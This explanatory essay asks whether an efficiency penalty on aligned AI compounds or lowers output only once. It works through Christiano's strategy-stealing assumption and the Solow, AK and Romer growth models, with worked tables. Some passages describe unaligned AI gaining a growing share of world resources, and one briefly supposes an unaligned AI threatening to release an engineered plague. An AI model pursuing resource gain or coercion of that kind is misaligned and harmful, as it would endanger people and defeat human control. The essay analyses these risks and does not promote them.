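# Does an efficiency penalty on aligned AI compound, or lower output only once?

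## What is the question, and why does the answer matter?

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and unaligned if it pursues some other goal. Developers may spend extra months training and testing an aligned system. It may then work more slowly because a person or a second model checks its output, and it may turn down a profitable action that an unaligned system would take. The *alignment penalty*, τ (tau), is the fraction by which aligned AI is less efficient than unaligned AI at a given activity. If an aligned system designs nine chips with the time and computing power that an unaligned system needs for ten, τ for chip design is 10%.

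An efficiency penalty on aligned AI could lower output by the same fraction every year without changing the growth rate. Or it could slow growth, in which case the people who insist on aligned AI would see their share of the world's resources shrink every year towards zero.

Most writers on AI safety call the penalty the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". According to *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, the word "tax" can mislead because the penalty includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. Machine-learning researchers usually measure something narrower. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Recent figures of this kind are small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average benchmark scores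 for models that received alignment training during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 5.35 points for a small Llama model after training on a full set of human preference data. But a point lost on a reasoning test does not correspond to any particular percentage of lost output, and two test scores cannot show whether the loss compounds over time.

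### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, while humans control the other 99% and have aligned AI working for them. Paul Christiano argued in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that humans might then hope to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources end up being used. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, as they can with money and computing power. Copying looks easiest when the strategy is to gather resources, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and give the profits to humans.

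Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a theorem about it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and the rules then divide one unit of something among the players, with no share below zero. The shares depend on everyone's actions and may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so that who a player is doesn't affect their share.

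A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation if it knows everyone else's strategies. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. When k = 100, for example, a coalition of 99% of the players can split into 99 groups, each as large as the remaining 1%. Each group independently draws its actions from the same strategy, possibly a random one, that the 1% is using. Because the game is symmetric, each of the 100 groups expects one hundredth of the prize, so the 99 groups together expect 99%.

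Taylor agreed with a commenter that the theorem only gives a large coalition a share in proportion to its size, and a further reply pointed to games in which a coalition of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half. Taylor also constructed a game in which any majority can take almost everything, so minorities get no guarantee. The coalition must also know its rivals' strategies, which is hard to arrange outside a game. The best way to gather resources depends on one's situation, so the coalition would have to copy how a rival chooses a plan to suit its situation.

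The alignment penalty breaks the symmetry. An aligned AI can copy an unaligned rival's plan exactly and still get less out of it, because it spends time on checks that the rival skips. Strategy stealing therefore requires aligned AI to be about as effective as its competitors. Taylor's theorem doesn't allow for differences in efficiency, so it can't be used to determine how much less effective aligned AI can be before the conclusion fails.

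Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and thought that an inability to align powerful AI was the most important. Several others have little to do with efficiency. An unaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would hurt people but not machines. A tiny faction could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the majority cannot sensibly copy that threat. One item is closer to the alignment penalty. Humans care about the present as well as the future, and if they put only a tenth of their resources into future influence while the unaligned AI puts in everything, an AI that started with 1% ends up with nearly 10% of the influence. Christiano called this a "one-time advantage", but Wei Dai, replying on the Alignment Forum, was not sure that description was right.

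Christiano thought the assumption was not really true but was a good enough approximation to reason with. Instead of copying a minority, a large majority can also stop it from doing harm. That works only while the majority remains a majority, so growth rates still matter.

### A loss that happens once and a loss that compounds

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay that builds on Christiano's, uses investment funds to illustrate the danger. An investor with $100 loses $50 of it to a rival firm. If the rival triples its money every year while the investor only doubles the remaining $50, the investor's share of the total falls towards zero and is below 2% after ten years. If both grow at the same rate, the rival's share stays at half.

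So the size of the first mistake matters much less than any difference in growth rates. Whether an efficiency penalty produces such a difference is another matter. Consider two blocs that start equal, one using aligned AI and the other unaligned AI. Call the fraction of their combined output that a bloc controls its *resource share*. (One can measure the share in capital instead.)

If the penalty lowers the aligned bloc's output once, by 10%, and both blocs then grow at the same rate, the aligned bloc produces 90 units for every 100 the unaligned bloc produces. Its share of their combined output stays at 90/190, or about 47%. If the penalty compounds, the aligned bloc might start with the same output as its rival but grow at 9% a year instead of 10%. With continuous compounding, its share after *t* years is 1/(1 + e^(0.01*t*)).

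| Years | Aligned share after a single 10% loss | Aligned share with growth of 9% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| 200 | 47.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 47.4% | 0.7% |

For the first ten years, the bloc with slower growth is better off than the bloc with a one-time loss, and at year ten the two are nearly equal. By the end of the century, the slower-growing bloc has 27% and the other still has 47%.

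The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's 99% and 1%. If the aligned 99% lose a tenth of their productivity once and both groups keep growing at the same rate, their share falls to 98.9%, which hardly matters. If they instead grow at 9% a year while the unaligned 1% grows at 10%, the 1% catches up after about 460 years.

*Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter by the economist Debraj Ray, points out that a single percentage point of growth can separate stagnation from prosperity within a generation. As a rule of thumb, dividing 69 by a growth rate in per cent gives the number of years a quantity takes to double. The rule also applies to gaps in growth, so if one bloc grows one point faster than another, the ratio of its output to the slower bloc's doubles every 69 years.

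The slower bloc does very well in absolute terms, becoming about 8,100 times richer after a century at 9% growth, but it may still have reason to mind that its neighbour is richer still. Christiano gives a reason for people who care about the very long run. He argues that what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars, which change so slowly that reaching them a few decades late makes little difference. Little is therefore lost if everybody grows more slowly, but if one side grows more slowly than the other, the resources it would have claimed go to someone with different aims. Someone who cares mainly about living standards over the next fifty years has much less reason to worry about their side's share of resources.

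*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result than any in the table. In its model, AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so an AI that leaves more to humans grows more slowly. If any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share falls to a baseline level or below, and a single well-aligned AI cannot prevent this. The result depends heavily on the assumption of proportional growth, which does not hold in some economies.

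A related dispute is whether one nation's lead over another in advanced AI fades or grows. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) simulated two economies, one of which has such a lead, under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations, imitation and slow adjustment of capital erode the lead. In others, the gains from using AI fund more hardware and better AI, and even a modest lead grows into dominance. Sytsma left alignment failures out of the model, and a lead is not quite the same as a penalty. A country that is merely behind can catch up by copying the leader's technology, but a bloc that insists on aligned AI still bears the penalty τ after it has copied everything else. The penalty might also be negative. Analysts at RAND, the research organisation that published Sytsma's study, suggest that actors who lose the sprint to advanced AI but manage its risks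 well could pull ahead later, because the early movers suffer the disruption.

### The economic vocabulary

Whether a gap widens depends on how this year's loss affects next year's production. *Output* is what an economy produces in a year. *Capital* is the stock of produced inputs that an economy can accumulate, such as machines, buildings, chips and robots. *Saving* is the part of output that goes into new capital instead of immediate use, and the saving rate (*s*) is saving as a fraction of output. *Depreciation* is the capital that wears out or becomes obsolete. *Productivity* (*A*) is how much output a given set of inputs yields.

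Suppose a bloc has 1,000 robots, which in one year produce goods worth 500 new robots. The bloc saves 20% of this output and builds 100 robots. Depreciation is 5%, so 50 old robots wear out, and the bloc starts the next year with 1,050. If an alignment penalty cuts productivity by a tenth, the same 1,000 robots produce goods worth only 450 new robots. The bloc then builds 90, 50 wear out as before, and it starts the next year with 1,040. The penalty reduces output this year and also leaves the bloc with 10 fewer robots to produce with next year.

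The loss doesn't necessarily compound, because the usefulness of an extra robot may depend on how many the bloc already has. If robots need human supervisors or land, and the supply of these is fixed, each new robot will add less output than the one before. Economists call this *diminishing returns to capital*. The bloc with fewer robots then gets more output from each new one, which works against the widening of the gap.

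A *level effect* raises or lowers output by a fixed ratio without changing the long-run growth rate, whereas a *growth effect* changes that rate. Robert Lucas considered the distinction fundamental and complained in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988) that even sophisticated discussions often blur it. In the standard growth model he reviewed, removing an inefficiency that lowers output by 5%, which he considered enormous, is a level effect. If the gain is spread over ten years, it adds half a percentage point to annual growth during that decade, and then the extra growth stops. Saving more also has a level effect in that model, making a society wealthier in the long run than one that saves less, but not faster-growing.

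If that model described an AI economy, most alignment penalties would belong in the middle column of the table. But the model takes the rate of technical progress as given, so an inefficiency cannot affect long-run growth. Lucas then argued that it could not explain why countries grow at such different rates, and looked for models in which people's decisions play a larger part.

The growth models relevant to the penalty first treat each bloc as a separate economy. The aligned bloc builds its capital by saving part of its own output, and it does not trade with its rival, borrow from it or fight it. Real blocs would surely do some of these things. Trade and lending can change the answer, so they are added later, after the isolated case is clear.

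If the blocs are separate, the outcome depends on how much output rises when a bloc adds capital and holds its other inputs fixed. Under diminishing returns, as in Robert Solow's 1956 model, doubling capital less than doubles output. Under constant returns, doubling capital exactly doubles output, as in the AK model, which is named for its formula, productivity *A* times capital *K*. Under increasing returns, doubling capital more than doubles output, and growth can speed up as the economy gets larger.

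## What does the penalty do when capital has diminishing returns?

If aligned AI is less efficient by a fixed fraction, the standard case of Robert Solow's growth model implies that output follows a lower path but eventually grows at the same rate. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* lets firms substitute capital for labour, and in its standard case an economy moves towards a path of steady growth whatever stock of capital it starts with. In Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar's earlier theory, each machine needed a fixed number of workers, so a slightly wrong saving rate would lead to growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow showed that substitution removes this instability.

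### How the Solow model works

Output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and productivity *A*:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the *capital share*. When capital rises by 1%, output rises by about α%. Owners of capital receive about a third of income in rich countries, so economists often set α at one third. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling capital alone raises it by only about 26%, as Plosser calculates in *The Search for Growth*. Sala-i-Martin (1990), in *Lecture Notes on Economic Growth (I)*, points out that the labour term, *L*, can also include non-human inputs that people cannot accumulate, such as land or energy.

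Each year the capital stock grows by what people save and shrinks by what wears out:

change in K = sY − δK

Here *s* is the saving rate and δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out in a year. Whelan (2014), in *The Solow Model*, a set of lecture slides, derives the model's main results from these two equations. (Solow himself measured output after replacing worn-out capital, so his version has no δ.)

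Suppose that labour grows at a rate *n* and that *A* stays the same for now. To keep the same amount of capital per worker, the economy must replace the machines that wear out and equip the new workers. When workers have few machines, each machine produces a lot, so saving more than covers both needs and capital per worker rises. But each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while it wears out just as fast. Saving eventually only just covers replacement and new workers, and capital per worker (*k*) stops rising. This is the *steady state*:

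s A k^α = (n + δ) k

Solving for *k* gives (sA/(n + δ))^(1/(1−α)). An economy that starts with more capital than this saves too little to maintain it, so capital per worker falls to the same level.

If technical progress raises *A* steadily, so that output per worker grows at a rate *g* in the long run, capital per worker must also grow at *g*. Investment must then cover *n* + *g* + δ instead of *n* + δ.

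### How much output the aligned bloc loses

Take two blocs with the same labour force, saving rate and rate of technical progress. One uses aligned AI, which makes everything it does less efficient by a fraction τ. Its productivity is then (1−τ)*A* instead of *A*. In the steady-state formula, this multiplies capital per worker by (1−τ)^(1/(1−α)). Output falls directly because productivity is lower, and falls again because there is less capital. Multiplying the two losses together gives the long-run ratio of the aligned bloc's output to its rival's:

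(1−τ) × (1−τ)^(α/(1−α)) = (1−τ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at one third, the exponent is 3/2, so a 10% penalty multiplies output by 0.9^1.5, which lowers it by 14.6%. If the two blocs would otherwise have been equal, the aligned one ends with 46.1% of their combined output. An aligned coalition that would otherwise have had 99% of the world's output ends with 98.8%.

The penalty could fall on saving instead. Perhaps aligned AI runs the existing factories just as well, but a tenth of the bloc's investment budget goes on safety tests that leave no new machines behind. The saving rate that matters for capital is then (1−τ)*s*. Capital per worker ends 14.6% lower, exactly as with the productivity penalty, because *s* and *A* enter the formula for capital in the same way. But each machine works as well as it did before, so output falls only because there are fewer machines:

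(1−τ)^(α/(1−α))

The exponent is now 1/2, and a 10% penalty lowers output by 5.1%. The aligned bloc ends with 48.7% of combined output, although its share of combined capital is still 46.1%.

Solow worked out the same algebra for an income tax. If a government takes a fraction *t* of income and spends it on consumption, the saving rate falls from *s* to *s*(1−*t*). Plosser describes a simulation by Robert King and Sergio Rebelo, who raised the tax rate in a Solow economy from 20% to 30%. Capital ended 18.2% lower and output about 6.5% lower than without the increase, and growth returned to the 2% a year that technical progress supplied. The formula for a saving penalty gives the same numbers. People keep 70% of their income instead of 80%, which multiplies output by (0.7/0.8)^(1/2), or 0.935.

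### Why a 10% penalty costs more than 10%

The productivity penalty immediately cuts output by a tenth. The bloc saves a fixed fraction of its output, so it now builds fewer machines, and its capital gradually falls by a tenth too. With α at one third, that loss of capital lowers output by about another 3.5%. Saving then falls again, which lowers output by a further 1.2%, and so on. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, adds up this series as 1 + α + α² + …, which equals 1/(1−α), or 3/2. The total is finite because each round of losses is a third as large as the last. It grows as α rises, and becomes very large when α is close to one.

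Jones adds a second feedback, through goods that firms use up in making other goods, such as steel and electricity. These account for roughly half of what firms produce, and including them raises the exponent from 3/2 to 3. If aligned AI were 10% less efficient at every stage of production, output would end up 27% lower, nearly twice the loss in the simple model. Growth would still return to its old rate.

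### Why the gap stops widening

The bloc with 1,000 robots shows how the gap stops widening. Its stock of robots grew by 5% a year, or by 4% with a 10% productivity penalty. Suppose the human workforce also grows by 5% a year, so that robots per worker would stay constant without the penalty.

With the penalty, output per robot starts at 0.45 instead of 0.5. The workforce now grows faster than the robot stock, so each robot has slightly more human labour to work with every year and produces more. By the time the bloc has 7% fewer robots than it would have had without the penalty, output per robot has risen to 0.47 and the stock is growing by 4.4%. When the gap reaches 14.6%, output per robot is back at 0.5 and the stock grows by 5% again. Aligned AI is still 10% less efficient, but each robot now has enough extra labour to offset the penalty.

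Sala-i-Martin shows the same thing on a graph. Capital per worker grows at the rate *s* *A* *k*^(α−1) minus (*n* + δ), which is the gap between a curve that falls as capital per worker rises and a flat line. A penalty lowers the curve, so capital per worker starts to shrink. As it shrinks, the economy moves back up the lowered curve until it meets the line again.

The return that savers earn follows the same pattern. In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns the extra output it produces, which is α*Y*/*K*. The steady-state formulas in *Growth* (2023), lecture notes for a macroeconomics course, imply that this return is αδ/*s* when neither labour nor productivity is growing, and α(*n* + *g* + δ)/*s* with growth. Neither expression contains *A*, so although the productivity penalty cuts the return by a tenth at first, the return recovers fully as capital becomes scarcer.

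A penalty on saving raises the return on capital and keeps it higher. A bloc that puts a tenth less of its output into machines can keep its capital growing at the normal rate only if each machine produces about 11% more. Solow's formula for the long-run return also has the saving rate in the denominator, so less saving means a higher return. He found that the economy tends to stabilise if people save more when returns are high. That extra saving would also recover part of the aligned bloc's loss.

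### How long the adjustment takes

The speed of adjustment follows from the ratio of capital to output, *K*/*Y*, or *x* for short. Capital grows at *s*/*x* − δ. Output grows at α times the growth rate of capital, plus (1−α)(*n* + *g*) from labour and technical progress. The growth rate of *x* is the growth rate of capital minus that of output:

(1−α)(s/x − n − g − δ)

In the steady state this is zero, so the steady-state ratio *x\** is *s*/(*n* + *g* + δ). Multiplying the growth rate by *x* gives the yearly change in the ratio:

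(1−α)(n + g + δ)(x* − x)

So the economy closes a fraction (1−α)(*n* + *g* + δ) of the remaining gap each year. Mankiw's *The Growth of Nations* (1995) uses rough figures for the United States: α of one third, labour growth of 1%, growth in output per worker of 2% and depreciation of 3%. With these figures, the economy closes two thirds of 6%, or 4%, of the gap each year and gets halfway to its steady state in about 17 years.

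Other reasonable numbers give a faster adjustment. Whelan assumes 6% depreciation and gets a speed of 6.7% a year, so the economy gets halfway in about ten years. But Mankiw notes that most studies of actual countries find a speed of about 2% a year, at which getting halfway takes 35 years. An AI economy might adjust much faster if its capital is mostly chips that soon become obsolete. If a quarter of the capital stock wore out each year and Mankiw's other figures stayed the same, the economy would get halfway in under four years.

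A bloc whose AI becomes 10% less productive loses a tenth of its output immediately, then another 4.6 percentage points as its capital slowly adjusts. A saving penalty doesn't reduce output at first, because the bloc still has all its old machines.

### Lower productivity and slower productivity growth

So far we have assumed that the penalty lowers *A* by a fixed fraction without changing its growth rate. If the penalty instead slows the growth of *A*, the loss compounds even in the Solow model. Diminishing returns to capital do not prevent this, because long-run growth in output per worker depends only on how fast *A* grows.

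*Using the Solow Growth Model*, a textbook chapter, compares two economies that start with the same output per worker. Technical progress raises that output by 1% a year in the long run in one economy and by 3% in the other. After 69 years, workers in the faster-growing economy produce 2.9 times as much. They do so with less capital per unit of output, because a faster-growing economy has to spread its saving over more growth.

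The table uses Mankiw's figures to show the percentage by which the aligned bloc's output falls short of its rival's under three different penalties of 10%. In the last column, technical progress raises output per worker by 1.8% a year in the long run instead of 2%.

| Years | Productivity 10% lower | Saving 10% lower | Productivity growth 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
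| 10 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 14.0% | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| 200 | 14.6% | 5.1% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 14.6% | 5.1% | 62.6% |

The bloc with slower productivity growth is better off than the bloc with lower productivity for almost 90 years, then falls further and further behind.

These penalties would be hard to distinguish using only a few years of growth figures. Just after its immediate loss of 10%, the bloc with lower productivity grows about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival, because it is building fewer machines. The bloc with slower productivity growth initially grows only about 0.13 points a year more slowly. Someone comparing early growth rates could easily conclude that the penalty compounds for the first bloc rather than the second.

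Whether the penalty compounds depends partly on where a bloc gets its technology. Mankiw argues that knowledge travels around the world fairly quickly, and that the best assumption may be that all countries share the same pool of it. If the aligned bloc can copy every new idea and use it with a 10% loss, its productivity stays at 90% of its rival's for ever, and the output gap eventually stops widening. If it has to make its own discoveries with less efficient AI, its productivity might grow more slowly, and in the Solow model the gap would then keep widening.

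### When diminishing returns are not enough

Solow noted that an economy can have more than one possible steady state. With some production functions, an economy that starts with little capital settles at a low steady state, while one that starts with more settles at a high one. If a small penalty eliminated the high steady state, the aligned bloc would fall to the low one. Its loss would still level off, but it could be far more than 14.6%.

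Solow also gave an example in which capital has diminishing returns but output per worker grows forever without technical progress. Output is (*a*√*K* + √*L*)², where *a* is a constant. Each unit of capital adds less than the one before, but never less than *a*². If *sa*² is greater than *n*, capital always grows faster than the labour force, so capital per worker rises without limit. The economy's growth rate approaches *sa*², so a bloc that saves a tenth less eventually grows a tenth more slowly, and its share of combined output shrinks towards zero. If *sa*² is only slightly greater than *n*, a small penalty on saving can end the growth in a bloc's output per worker, while output per worker in the rival bloc keeps growing.

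The loss levels off only if the return on extra capital keeps falling until saving can no longer make capital grow faster than labour. This always happens in the standard formula with α below one, because the return falls towards zero as capital becomes plentiful.

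## What does the penalty do when capital has constant returns?

In the Solow model, the gap between the blocs stops widening because each machine produces more as machines become scarce relative to workers. The AK model has no such correction, because output is proportional to capital:

Y = AK

For an economy in which machines can do everything that workers do, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Saving and depreciation work as before:

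change in K = sAK − δK

Dividing both sides by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

g = sA − δ

The growth rate does not depend on the amount of capital, so growth does not slow as machines accumulate. A penalty on productivity turns *A* into (1−τ)*A*, and a penalty on saving turns *s* into (1−τ)*s*. Either penalty lowers the growth rate by τ*sA*, immediately and permanently.

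If the bloc with 1,000 robots needs no human workforce, a 10% productivity penalty keeps output per robot at 0.45 for good, and the bloc's growth stays at 4% a year instead of recovering to 5%.

### A 10% penalty over a century

Suppose a bloc saves 30% of its output (*s* = 0.3), each machine produces half its own value in a year (*A* = 0.5), and 5% of machines wear out each year (δ = 0.05). The bloc then grows by 10% a year. A 10% penalty lowers *sA* from 15% to 13.5%, so growth falls to 8.5%. If an aligned and an unaligned bloc start with equal capital, the aligned bloc's share of their combined capital after *t* years is 1/(1 + e^(0.015*t*)), which is 18% after a century. If the penalty falls on productivity, the aligned bloc's share of output is slightly lower, at 17%, because each of its machines also produces less.

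A 10% penalty has cut growth by 15%, because the bloc has to replace worn-out machines before it can add any. For every 100 machines, it used to build 15 new ones a year, of which 5 were replacements. It now builds 13.5 and still needs 5 replacements, so the net addition falls from 10 to 8.5. In general, a penalty τ cuts growth by a fraction τ(*g* + δ)/*g*, where *g* is the growth rate before the penalty and δ is the depreciation rate.

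The penalty slows growth more when capital wears out faster. Suppose that a quarter of the capital stock wears out each year, as it might if most capital were chips, and that *A* is high enough for the bloc to still grow by 10% a year without the penalty. Then *sA* is 35%, and a 10% penalty lowers growth to 6.5%. The aligned bloc's share of capital falls to 3% in a century. With a penalty above 29%, the bloc could not replace the capital that wears out, and its economy would shrink. In the Solow model, faster depreciation only brought the economy to its steady state sooner.

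The aligned bloc can grow as fast as the unaligned one if it saves more. With *A* down to 0.45, it needs to save a third of its output instead of 30% to grow by 10% a year. Its people then consume 14% less than the people of an unaligned bloc with the same capital, but the gap stays at 14%.

In an AK economy, a lower saving rate slows growth for as long as it lasts. If humans keep spending more on the present every year, an unaligned AI's advantage therefore keeps growing, which supports Wei Dai's doubt that the AI gains only a "one-time advantage".

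When capital has constant returns, a one-time loss leaves a proportional gap that neither widens nor closes. Lebre de Freitas (2024), in *Economic Growth Models*, points out that two AK economies with the same technology and saving rate grow at the same rate wherever they start. If a bloc loses a tenth of its machines in an accident, it will always have a tenth fewer than it would have had, whereas a Solow economy would gradually make up the loss.

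### When productivity also rises

So far *A* has been constant. If robots also get better at building robots, *A* rises and growth speeds up. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. The growth gap between the blocs is τ*sA*, so it widens too, even if τ stays at 10% and both blocs get every improvement at the same time.

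The table shows the aligned bloc's share of combined capital, starting from equal capital and using the figures above. In the last column, *A* rises by 2% a year in both blocs.

| Years | 1% penalty, constant A | 10% penalty, constant A | 10% penalty, rising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 46.3% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 32.1% | 21.6% |
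| 100 | 46.3% | 18.2% | 0.8% |

If *A* is constant, a 1% penalty lowers the aligned bloc's share almost as much in a century as a 10% productivity penalty ever does in the Solow model. If *A* rises, the gap between the blocs' growth rates doubles in 35 years, from 1.5 percentage points to 3. By the end of the century, the unaligned bloc would be growing by more than 100% a year, so something outside the model, such as a shortage of land or energy, might well have slowed growth by then.

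### When savers respond to the penalty

A fixed saving rate is a simplification, since people may save less if saving earns less. In the AK model, a unit of capital earns *A* − δ after depreciation. Let ρ (rho) be the rate at which people discount the future, and let θ (theta) measure how much they dislike consuming unequal amounts at different times. If people plan their saving to get the most out of their consumption over time, the growth rate is:

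g = (A − δ − ρ)/θ

People put off consumption when the return on capital exceeds their impatience, and the more they dislike uneven consumption, the less they put off.

When saving responds to the return on capital, a productivity penalty lowers growth by τ*A*/θ, compared with τ*sA* when the saving rate is fixed. The first loss is larger if 1/θ is greater than *s*. Lebre de Freitas finds that when θ is one and the saving rate is 20%, a change in *A* affects growth five times as much as it would if saving were fixed. The lower return discourages saving, which slows growth further.

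The penalty can also lower growth by less than it would with fixed saving. If ρ is 5% and θ is 4, the bloc in the example chooses to save 30% and grows by 10%, as before. A 10% penalty then lowers growth to 8.75%, because people respond to being poorer by saving at a very slightly higher rate. If θ is 2 and people are much less patient, with ρ at 25%, the bloc starts with the same saving and growth, but the penalty lowers growth to 7.5%. After a century, the aligned bloc has 22% of combined capital in the patient case and 8% in the impatient one.

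Wasted investment has the same effect. If a tenth of every investment budget produces no machines, each unit of saving buys only 0.9 machines, and the saver earns (1−τ)*A* − δ, the same return as on machines that are a tenth less productive.

### Why economists proposed constant returns

Economists who wanted to explain lasting growth without taking technical progress as given looked for reasons why capital might escape diminishing returns.

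In *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), Paul Romer noted that productivity growth in the world's leading economy rose from about zero in the eighteenth-century Netherlands to 2.3% a year in the United States after 1890, which is hard to reconcile with diminishing returns. He argued that firms cannot keep all their knowledge secret, so when one firm invests in knowledge, others learn from it. The economy as a whole therefore need not face diminishing returns, even though each firm does on its own investment.

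A simplified version appears in Romer (1994), *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*. Suppose a firm that doubles its own capital raises its output by 26%, as in the Solow model with α at one third. If every firm doubles its capital, the firms also learn more from one another, which raises productivity for all of them. If this spillover raises productivity by 59%, total output doubles (1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 2), and the economy as a whole behaves like the AK model.

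The effect of an alignment penalty then depends on whether knowledge spreads between the blocs. If each bloc learns only from its own firms, each is a separate AK economy and the gap widens for ever. If instead the blocs have equal workforces and learn equally from all the capital in the world, the aligned bloc ends up with less capital per worker but still benefits from its rival's discoveries. The return on its own capital therefore rises until the two blocs grow at the same rate. With a 10% productivity penalty, the aligned bloc's output eventually settles 14.6% below its rival's, the same as in the Solow model. The penalty also slows the unaligned bloc, which has less to learn from its rival. In the numerical example, both end up growing by about 9.3% a year instead of 10%.

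Unlike the AK model, Romer's original model has increasing returns to knowledge, while diminishing returns in research keep growth below a ceiling. In one version, where people are willing to postpone consumption, a small addition to one country's knowledge encourages more investment there. Its lead over an otherwise identical country can then keep growing forever, even though both countries' growth rates approach the same ceiling. In such an economy, a penalty that applied only once might make a bloc fall further and further behind.

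Lucas's source of constant returns is human capital, meaning people's skills. In his model, workers divide their time between producing goods and learning, and a given share of time spent learning raises their skill by the same percentage whatever their current level. If full-time learning would raise skill by 10% a year, workers who spend a fifth of their time learning improve by 2% a year. Individuals seem to learn less as they get older, but Lucas replied that this may only be because they have fewer years left to use what they learn. The model also requires each generation to start at a skill level proportional to the level older people have reached.

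Treating learning and production separately distinguishes two penalties that the AK formula combines. If learning becomes 10% less effective and workers spend the same time on it, skill grows by 1.8% a year instead of 2%, and the loss compounds. If workers become 10% less productive at making goods but learn just as well, output is lower but long-run growth is the same.

Rebelo (1990), *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, generalises the point. In its basic model, one sector uses capital to make more capital, and another uses capital and land to make consumer goods. Growth depends on productivity in the first sector, not the second. A tax on investment or on all income permanently lowers the growth rate, as a fall in *A* does, while a tax on consumption lowers the level of consumption but not its growth rate. By the same reasoning, if aligned AI is 10% worse at making consumer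 goods and just as good at making machines, its users always consume 10% less but do not fall further behind.

Rebelo also showed that growth can continue even if most of the economy has diminishing returns, as long as people can make a "core" of capital goods without using land or anything else in fixed supply, directly or indirectly. In his version with both machines and skills, each helps to produce the other, and growth depends on a weighted average of productivity in making machines and in building skills. A penalty on only one of these still compounds, but more slowly than the same penalty on both.

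These permanent effects make bad policies far more harmful. King and Rebelo, in *Public Policy and Economic Growth*, found that raising income tax by 10% could reduce welfare 40 times as much in basic models of this kind as in the basic neoclassical model, which is in the same family as Solow's.

### Must returns be exactly constant?

Lucas pointed out that with even slightly diminishing returns to learning, growth in his model eventually stops, however much time people spend learning. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, added that slightly increasing returns are just as much of a problem for such models. Suppose that output is proportional to *K*^1.05 instead of *K*, so that 20% more capital produces a little over 21% more output. Economists might be unable to detect such a small difference in the data. Yet if the economy saves a tenth of its output and its capital is worth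 about one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Solow thought it unreasonable to expect returns to be exactly constant.

If the exponent is slightly below one, the aligned bloc's loss eventually levels off, though it may be very large by then. With Solow's exponent of 1.05, a 10% penalty delays the bloc's infinite output from year 200 to year 222. By year 200, its capital has grown by a factor of 10^20, but its share is zero because its rival's capital is infinite. Solow warned against taking such calculations literally, but they do show that the steady widening in the table above requires an exponent of exactly one.

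Exponential growth still requires returns to take an exact value if research raises *A*. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) shows that, in a model where the economy invests in both capital and research, the returns to the two must add up to exactly one. If the sum is above one, output goes to infinity at a finite date, and if it is below one, the growth rate keeps falling.

Romer replied that every model of steady growth needs an equation like this, including Solow's own. For technical progress to raise productivity by a constant percentage each year, the yearly gain must be exactly proportional to the level already reached. If the gain rose even slightly more than proportionally, productivity too would become infinite at a finite date. People don't reject models of population growth for needing such an exact condition, because they understand that exponential growth is a convenient approximation.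 Growiec, in *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, likewise argues that steady exponential growth always needs some exact condition, so needing one is not a good reason to reject a particular model.

This is a fair defence of the AK model, but it does not establish what an alignment penalty does. Solow's exact condition concerns technical progress, which continues at the same rate if the penalty only lowers productivity once or wastes some saving. The AK model's condition concerns the growth of capital, which the penalty slows directly. If two economies had both grown by 2% a year for a century, one as Solow's model describes and the other as the AK model describes, the same penalty would compound only in the second.

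Returns do not have to be constant from the start, as Solow's 1956 example of growth without technical progress showed. Rebelo cites a similar model by Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, in which output is the sum of an AK part and an ordinary part that uses labour. While capital is scarce, the ordinary part dominates and returns diminish. As capital accumulates, the AK part comes to dominate, and growth settles at *sA* − δ. A productivity or saving penalty then lowers long-run growth by τ*sA*, as in the simple model, though the economy might look like a Solow one in its early decades.

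Returns to capital might also be constant without any luck if machines could do all the work. One of Romer's basic facts of growth is that people can replicate physical activities, so a second identical factory with identical workers and materials doubles output. Normally this requires twice the workers as well as twice the machines. If machines could do everything, including building and repairing other machines, doubling the machines would be enough, provided there was also plenty of land and minerals for the second factory.

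## Can a one-time loss be almost as large as a compounding one?

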